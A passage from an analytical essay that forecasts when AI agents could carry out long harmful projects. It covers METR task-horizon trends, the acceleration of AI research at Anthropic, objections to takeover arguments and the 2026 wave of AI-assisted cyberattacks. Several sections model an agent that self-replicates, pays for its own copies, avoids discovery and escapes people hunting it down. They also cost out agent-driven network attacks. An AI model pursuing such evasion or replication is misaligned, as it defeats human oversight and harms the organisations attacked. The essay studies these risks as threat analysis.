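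A colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A team saves little time on an hour's work but more on larger projects. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, agents could soon move from week-long to year-long projects faster than the old doubling time predicts. Agents already seem able to do some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler, which turns code into instructions a computer can run. Some harmful projects are easier to divide among many agents than others. Searching a thousand networks for weaknesses can be split into a thousand jobs, but staying hidden gets harder as the number of copies grows, because any of them might make a mistake.

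### The record of past forecasts

Cotra's predictions show how quickly a careful forecast can fail. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her forecast to 24 in case the faster recent progress continued. Five weeks later, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. With ten months left in the year, even the old seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to 32, above Cotra's forecast.

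In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The latest rough estimate is about a work week, so that revised guess may be too high.

Todd (2026) found the same tendency much more widely in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored 18 months of predictions, including some by superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events.

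| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

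Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were above average. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his early forecasts. When progress sped up in 2024, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's January forecast was a similar compromise. Todd also read test scores on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial. With steady progress, that rise can be about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

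Some forecasts were too aggressive. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Progress has run at 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before. In August, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, less than a third of the length in his fast scenario. Models passed eight hours by the following February, so that scenario was about six months too early.

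Forecasters also did better on 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was basically right on two tests, including FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), and fairly close on two others. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, the skill most relevant to harmful agents among those tested.

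The forecasting record supports extending the recent trend rather than assuming a return to the old one, but the record is short and the misses aren't independent. Most of them follow from the acceleration that began in 2024. Anyone who trusted the newest trend would have predicted that acceleration correctly on every test, and a break in the trend in 2027 would make the same people wrong on every test. Fast gains on tests have so far had little effect on employment and economic output, as Todd and most other forecasters expected, so a forecast of test results can be accurate while a forecast of their consequences is too early.

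### What could slow the trend

Companies need more computing power to train and run better models, and each doubling requires more money, chips and electricity than the last. Part of the recent progress may also have come from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which can't continue indefinitely. Developers could expand it quickly because it began as a small part of training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training budget, the company can make it 50 times larger without doubling the total. Once it uses half the budget, even doubling it requires increasing the total by 50%.

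AI can offset a shortage of computing power by helping researchers use computers more efficiently. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observed that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a lack of computing power, which is evidence against a severe limit. The limit could still appear later if some new methods work only in larger training runs, because developers who can't enlarge their runs would then find fewer improvements. Davidson notes that METR foresaw no such bottleneck in its investigation of Anthropic.

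Training data for long tasks could run short too. Somebody has to design each practice project and a way to score it, and an agent has to attempt it many times. An agent working at five times human speed would need 17 days of continuous running for one attempt at a project that takes a person 2,000 hours, and the only training signal at the end may be that the attempt failed. Developers can score intermediate stages, but then they must know what good progress looks like before the project is finished.

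Judgment is also hard to train, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the result. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says this kind of training is poorly suited to choosing a new research direction. If long projects depend more on such choices than short ones do, the methods that took agents from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting a week may take them more slowly from a week to a year.

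METR has seen no slowdown in its measurements so far, but that doesn't rule out a plateau just ahead, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR chooses not to fit an S-shaped curve because small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of where progress levels off.

A moderate slowdown wouldn't postpone the date by much. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, agents reach a 2,000-hour horizon in 28 months instead of 20. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, they need about 33 months. Only a plateau below 2,000 hours would prevent them from reaching it. AI research by AI could also shorten the doubling time, and agents would then reach 2,000 hours sooner than all these estimates.

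### Task length is only a stand-in for danger

An accounting system and a campaign to evade investigators might each take an expert 2,000 hours. The formula gives the same date for both, although the campaign involves opponents and isn't easy to practise. Even within software, Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI models, so a doubling time that is constant on tasks of up to 30 hours may not stay constant on much longer ones.

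A safer method is to divide a harmful project into the abilities it needs and estimate each separately. The table does this for an invented case of self-supporting replication, again with a test horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Part of the project | Length in expert time | Discount for real conditions | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a network | 40 hours | None | None |
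| Installing copies and paying for them | 160 hours | 5 | 16 months |
| Avoiding discovery | 160 hours | 33 | 25 months |

The estimated date depends on the slowest part, so faster progress in programming alone would not bring it forward. Most of the 25 months come from the discount for avoiding discovery, which is the number researchers have measured least. The estimated wait is zero for damage that requires only one night's access to the network, without copies or hiding.

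## Checking whether the estimate depends on an intelligence explosion

The estimate of 20 months for a 2,000-hour project assumes that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take less time as AI did more of the work of improving AI. Doublings could also start to take longer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

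### Shorter and longer doublings

From a present horizon of 40 hours, the project is 5.6 doublings away. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and that each one after it takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

3.6 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Horizon after 12 months | After 24 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
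| 10% longer than the last | 26 months | 320 hours | 1,600 hours | 3,300 hours |
| As long as the last | 20 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours | 12,900 hours |
| 10% less than the last | 16 months | 580 hours | 55,000 hours | 5.3 million hours |

In the bottom row, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n increases and the total time approaches 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, so under the formula infinitely many doublings would fit in before December 2029. Real growth would stop following the formula well before then, if only because the world has a finite number of computers. Even so, this case reaches 2,000 hours only about four months earlier than steady growth does, because the threshold is fewer than six doublings away, which is too few for the shortening to add up to much.

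The 10% figure is invented, and stronger feedback would save more time. If each doubling took 25% less time than the last, agents would reach 2,000 hours in about 12 months. Feedback also saves more time when the threshold is further away. Making each doubling 10% shorter than the last saves 11 days if the threshold is a 160-hour project, and ten months if it is a 20,000-hour project. So people who think agents are far from dangerous have more reason to care about an explosion than people who think they are close.

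An explosion mostly changes the period after agents cross the threshold. The horizon takes about a year to go from 2,000 hours to 20,000 with steady growth, but six months with 10% shortening. People would then have half as long to learn from the first disasters before agents could attempt much larger projects.

The argument would fail if the horizon levelled off below the threshold of 2,000 hours. Suppose the horizon doubles in the next 3.6 months, and each later 3.6-month period brings 15% fewer doublings than the one before. The horizon then passes 2,000 hours after about 42 months and levels off near 4,100. If each period instead brings 20% fewer doublings, the horizon levels off at 1,280 hours and agents never reach the threshold. To refute the argument, sceptics need to show that there is a ceiling like this. Evidence against an intelligence explosion isn't enough, although much of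 the public debate is about whether one will happen.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from companies' own statements. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating this question at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

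METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

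METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computation used to train models) was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

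The result is relevant to Anthropic's safety framework, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing or other inputs.

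In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought that it already had. The public measurement has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the true figure is above or below two, and a company that waits for proof will probably act late.

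### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic's progress may have sped up because the company began to benefit from the training method behind reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. The commenter nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

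This would explain why the industry's best models didn't speed up twice. METR's time horizons also seem consistent with it. If the best models had begun improving twice as fast in late 2025, the horizon's doubling time should have roughly halved. But the November estimate of 3.6 months is about the same as January's estimates for models released since 2024, though METR used different tasks in the two months.

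An industry can also appear to accelerate when a faster-growing company overtakes a slower one. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026 because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total.

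dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a major factor.

Anthropic's staff do appear to be handing a lot of work to Claude. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the company's estimate that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, also attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That deserves some weight, but the 80% is still a guess, and nostalgebraist's explanation is good enough that the true share could be much lower.

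### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because research is only one input and AI does not directly give a company more chips or data. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb.

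Cotra's calculation has three steps. The first separates training compute from "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more ability out of the same computation. Suppose multipliers used to account for a share s of all progress. If they start to grow x times as fast while training compute grows as before, the overall pace becomes sx + (1 − s) times what it was. For the overall pace to double, x must be 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

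Finding multipliers takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In the second step, Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If the supply of computers grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by a factor equal to the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each had ten working days for every one that actually passes. A team of ten would get less done than this, because its members have to coordinate and get in one another's way.

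The answer depends heavily on its inputs. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive, while with its upper figure of 3 they would need to be 16 to 25 times as productive, before accounting for discoveries becoming harder. If labour mattered only half as much as computers, the second step would use cubes instead of squares and give a factor of 8 to 27.

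Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which fits Cotra's guess, but other evidence suggests smaller numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before, though others at METR disagreed. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey published in May reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a factor of four very unlikely.

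These estimates are all several months older than METR's assessment, and each measures something slightly different. A tenfold speedup is possible, but I don't put much weight on the agreement between Cotra's guess and the staff's reports, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

### Davidson's three-stage loop

Faster progress does not prove that an intelligence explosion is coming. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, which depends on a loop with three stages.

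| Stage | What it requires | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Agents take over useful parts of researchers' work | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Labour can make up for a shortage of computers | Stronger than expected, but a shortage could still hold research back |
| More research effort produces better models | Useful discoveries don't become too hard to find | Slightly stronger than expected |

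Every stage of the loop has to work, since a million AI researchers are of little use without enough computers to run their experiments. The feedback also has to be strong enough. Suppose one doubling of AI's ability brings enough extra research to cause g further doublings, which cause g² more, and so on. The total, including the first doubling, is 1/(1 − g) if g is less than 1, so the feedback fades, but the total has no limit if g is 1 or more.

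Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts g between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would turn ten doublings that people would have achieved anyway into 11 to 12.5. One of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration, has since weakened, at least for Anthropic. The others concern the cost of further progress, which can't be settled from METR's public figures.

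### Compute and diminishing returns

The most familiar objection to an intelligence explosion is that ideas need testing. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that agents can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but the experiments still have to wait for computers, electricity and clean data.

Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against a severe limit of this kind, but it doesn't rule out reaching one soon. Suppose that researchers used to spend 24% of a project waiting for computers, and that nothing shortens the wait. If they do everything else ten times as fast, the whole project goes 3.2 times as fast. Cotra's square-root formula gives the same answer, so it would be hard to tell from today's evidence which is right. If researchers become a hundred times as fast, the formula gives a tenfold speed-up, but with a fixed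 wait the project goes only about four times as fast, and could never go much faster.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no clear bottleneck was in sight, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the finding deserves.

Agents also cost money to run. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of agent users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August. dprkay calculates that even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable. Cheaper models might delay that limit, and so would revenue, as long as it keeps rising.

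Diminishing returns would remain a problem even if companies had all the computers they wanted. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

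Patel replies that many useful ideas are still there to be found. An AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because its components already existed. Agents are good at combining known ideas and trying thousands of variations, and AI research offers quick, measurable results. This is a decent account of where the next few years of discoveries could come from, but it does less to answer the objection about computers, because testing all those variations requires computers too.

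### Forecasts with and without further acceleration

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would prefer keeping only its AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their simplest model, which assumes progress continues at its recent pace, gives July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty. A fuller model, in which automation speeds up research further, gives a median of February 2027.

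Feedback therefore moves their date by five to seven months at most, and part of that difference comes from the fuller model's higher estimate of present AI's research judgment. As with the 2,000-hour project, most of the conclusion holds without an intelligence explosion.

The dates themselves deserve less confidence. The same group now infers from METR's report that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, and they say they don't yet know why the model was wrong. Forecasters can overcorrect after a surprise, especially when most of the evidence for it is secret.

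### Counting AI's help twice

The 20-month estimate already reflects the help AI gives developers, because the 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models whose developers were already using agents. A finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress is therefore no reason to halve the estimate. The date would come sooner only if AI helped developers more than it does now.

We can check how much the estimate depends on AI's help by removing that help from the calculation. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, doublings without it would take about 6.1 months, and agents would need about 35 months to reach 2,000 hours. But this probably overcorrects for AI's help. Epoch AI found that reasoning models seemed to drive the recent acceleration in its measures of ability, and that acceleration began before agents were much use to researchers. Anthropic's speed-up also may not apply to the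 whole industry.

Steady growth can still involve feedback. If ideas get harder to find, researchers need more help each year just to keep the same pace, as Cotra and Naam point out. The doubling time may stay at 3.6 months only because agents keep getting more useful. So although the 20-month estimate doesn't need an intelligence explosion, it may well need AI to keep contributing to AI research. If that contribution stalled, the doubling time would probably get longer.

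In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for concentrating on whether a model could fully automate research and missing the possibility of a large acceleration well before then. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and thinks people could not handle that speed even if progress never accelerated further.

### Why a bounded system can still be dangerous

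Suppose progress stops permanently once agents have a 2,000-hour horizon. Companies and criminals can still run the existing agents.

Patel estimates that AI already works at about ten times human speed. At that rate, an agent running day and night would finish a year-long project in just over eight days. If the agent does an hour of expert work for $5 (an invented price), each attempt at the project costs $10,000. A group with $200,000, enough to hire one expert for a year, could then pay for 20 attempts. With a 50% success rate and unrelated targets, about ten would succeed.

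Copying also removes the usual limit on expertise, which is the years it takes to train each human specialist, because a second copy of an agent needs only another computer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total humans can do. Much of that growth comes from more computers and more efficient models, and could continue for a while after the best models stopped improving.

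Training would probably keep getting cheaper as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that only a few companies could afford to train would become a hundred times cheaper to train in just over four years. This would not raise the highest level of ability available, but more and more people would be able to reach it.

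Institutions don't speed up to match faster technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past century's technological changes arriving in a decade, with people thinking no faster than they did. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Their argument is about a broad acceleration of technology, but a security team that meets weekly would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale if attackers worked ten times as fast as people do.

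Agents can gain only so much from numbers and speed, though. Smith notes that Naam thinks large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places, so an identity check that stops one copy may stop the others too.

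## Allowing for obstacles, defences and the time they take to build

The dates estimated so far assume that nobody makes a harmful project harder in the meantime. An agent with the necessary ability may still lack money, computers or access to its target, and people can use the remaining time to strengthen their defences. How much these obstacles and defences delay the danger depends on the type of harm and on whether a person is directing the agent.

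### Why ability may not bring power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long delay. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because companies take a long time to turn new methods into good products, and organisations take longer still to adopt them. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to reorganise their factories around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. Benchmarks track progress in methods and are a poor guide to progress in products and adoption. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that we can't judge whether products are useful by evaluating the model they're built on.

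Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change things in the world. A model that could run a power station can't affect one until somebody connects it to the controls. Many researchers who worry about losing control try to give capable systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into keeping those systems from gaining power, through monitoring, automatic cut-offs and permissions limited to what each task needs. For catastrophic risks in general, they favour resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. In a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

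This argument challenges the idea of a danger threshold, but it applies much better to economic effects than to crime. A hospital has to satisfy its doctors, lawyers and regulators before it relies on an agent, while a thief needs nobody's approval and can use a tool that fails half the time. Slow adoption may even help the thief, if the hospital is also slow to adopt better defences. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI resembles past technologies. That is right, because a gradual start is weak evidence of how quickly later effects will arrive.

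The point about power is harder to answer. An agent can't control a government or company without access that people mostly have to give it, and they can revoke that access if they notice a problem in time.

### Whether a modest advantage brings control

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes a related objection to the claim that AI somewhat more capable than any human would take control. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern person, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person is more powerful because of other people's accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, so we shouldn't expect one entity slightly cleverer than a person to produce better weapons alone.

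Intelligence also seems to matter less in contests than one might think. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty help people gain power, and an AI system may have none of them. Its opponents will also have AI tools, so the relevant comparison is with people who use them.

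This objection is weakest against large numbers of agents. Grace partly recognised this, saying that a million civilisations' worth of AI thought could probably take over, while slightly more than one genius's worth could not. An agent working day and night at ten times human speed, which is Patel's estimate, puts in as many hours as 42 full-time employees. About 2,400 such agents would match the working hours of 100,000 people, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for its July hacking tests. Hours are a crude measure, though, because agents in large groups duplicate one another's work, and much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building and running enormous plants, which no amount of thinking could replace.

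Grace also thought people might distrust AI systems too much to give them influence. So far, companies have given agents broad access to their code and computers because the agents are useful. That removes one of the obstacles she described, at least inside those companies, although the agents still have no property or legal rights.

She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but saw no good argument that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. The objections apply mostly to the highest threshold, control of major institutions, where an agent would have to overcome a whole society. They apply less to an agent that only has to damage something, because it can look for one badly protected target among thousands.

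### Obstacles for an agent with and without a human partner

Most practical obstacles to a harmful project are much lower when a person is involved.

| Obstacle | A person directs the agent | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The person pays, often a few hundred dollars for an attack | It must earn or steal enough to cover its costs |
| Computers | The person rents them or buys illegally resold access to a model | It must open an account or break into suitable machines |
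| Identity checks | The person passes them, or uses somebody else's account | It must pass them or find a way round |
| Detection | The person loses an attempt and chooses another target | It may lose its copies and its source of income |
| Defenders' use of AI | The attack has to succeed before they respond | It has to keep escaping for as long as it runs |

Money is hardly an obstacle to a directed attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that AISI's median cost for taking over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At the higher figure, 100 attempts would cost under $43,000, though a criminal would first have to get around the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

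Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has published a record listing 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that programmers working on the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Each fix leaves attackers with one fewer flaw to use once users install it.

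Defence is still harder than attack to hand over to agents. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in September. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it works, but a defender often gets none, because a quiet week may mean good security or an undetected intruder. Defenders also risk more from mistakes, since a faulty repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, while an attacker who fails can usually try again. Chismon concluded that a person must weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

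This gives the attacker the same advantage that agents have on tests with quick scoring. Chismon says that defence by autonomous agents is not ready to rely on. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging further automation partly by how far its mistakes could spread and how easily people could undo them. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, a system in which agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

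### The attacks of autumn 2026

People had begun using agents for real attacks before the autumn. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. But officials had expected far more. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. By late September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks.

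Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in an article early in the autumn that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had described in April as a potential danger to economies and national security. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert took this as evidence that the warnings had gone too far, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked.

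A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his earlier argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still expected people to muddle through, and saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

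On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, says the attackers combined agent software designed for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used to carry out an October breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

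The NCSC's account is also good evidence for the optimists. None of the weaknesses attackers used were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they could not already get. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but they were noisy, which made them easy to detect. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

That last finding probably underrepresents quiet attacks, because the NCSC can only count the attacks it has seen, and noisy ones are the easiest to see. The agency also warns that future attack software may be stealthier. An attack that good practice could prevent will still succeed against organisations that don't follow it, and many have neglected the basics for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good practice stops 95% of attacks and that 60% of organisations follow it. Attackers would still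 succeed in 43% of attempts on organisations chosen at random (40% plus 5% of the other 60%). Good practice would have prevented nearly nine in ten of those successes.

So far, the autumn's attacks resemble an increase in familiar crime more than a new kind of disaster. They show that people can turn the agents' abilities into harm within weeks, which is evidence against a delay of decades. No agent in these attacks is known to have set its own target, paid its own costs or survived a determined effort to hunt it down. Most attackers also only had access to models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. After AISI's results on that model, the NCSC said on 1 December that it was possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those below its recommended standards. It added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any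 well-protected organisation.

### How abilities spread through open-weight models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use and ban people who misuse it, but loses both abilities once it publishes the model's parameters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was released first to selected security partners, but anyone could download it within about a month of its August announcement.

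Researchers usually measure the lag in time. They take an open-weight model's score and look for the earliest closed model that did as well. Besides Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists several such comparisons, there are estimates from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the method to METR's data on task length. The two most recent estimates are by Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

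| Source | Date | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
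| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The estimates disagree partly because the researchers used different tests and dates. The lag also grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

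A model's hacking skills can also differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%). But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. Lee and Barry's estimate is based on GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later, so the lag in hacking may have shrunk since October.

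Assuming a lag of six to seven months, the earlier estimate for a downloadable model with Astra's hacking ability narrows to March or April 2027. The NCSC uses a lag of four to six months and says only that open-weight models will probably reach comparable ability during 2027. With either lag, defenders have a few months between the first demonstration and general availability. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that this leaves them less time to prepare.

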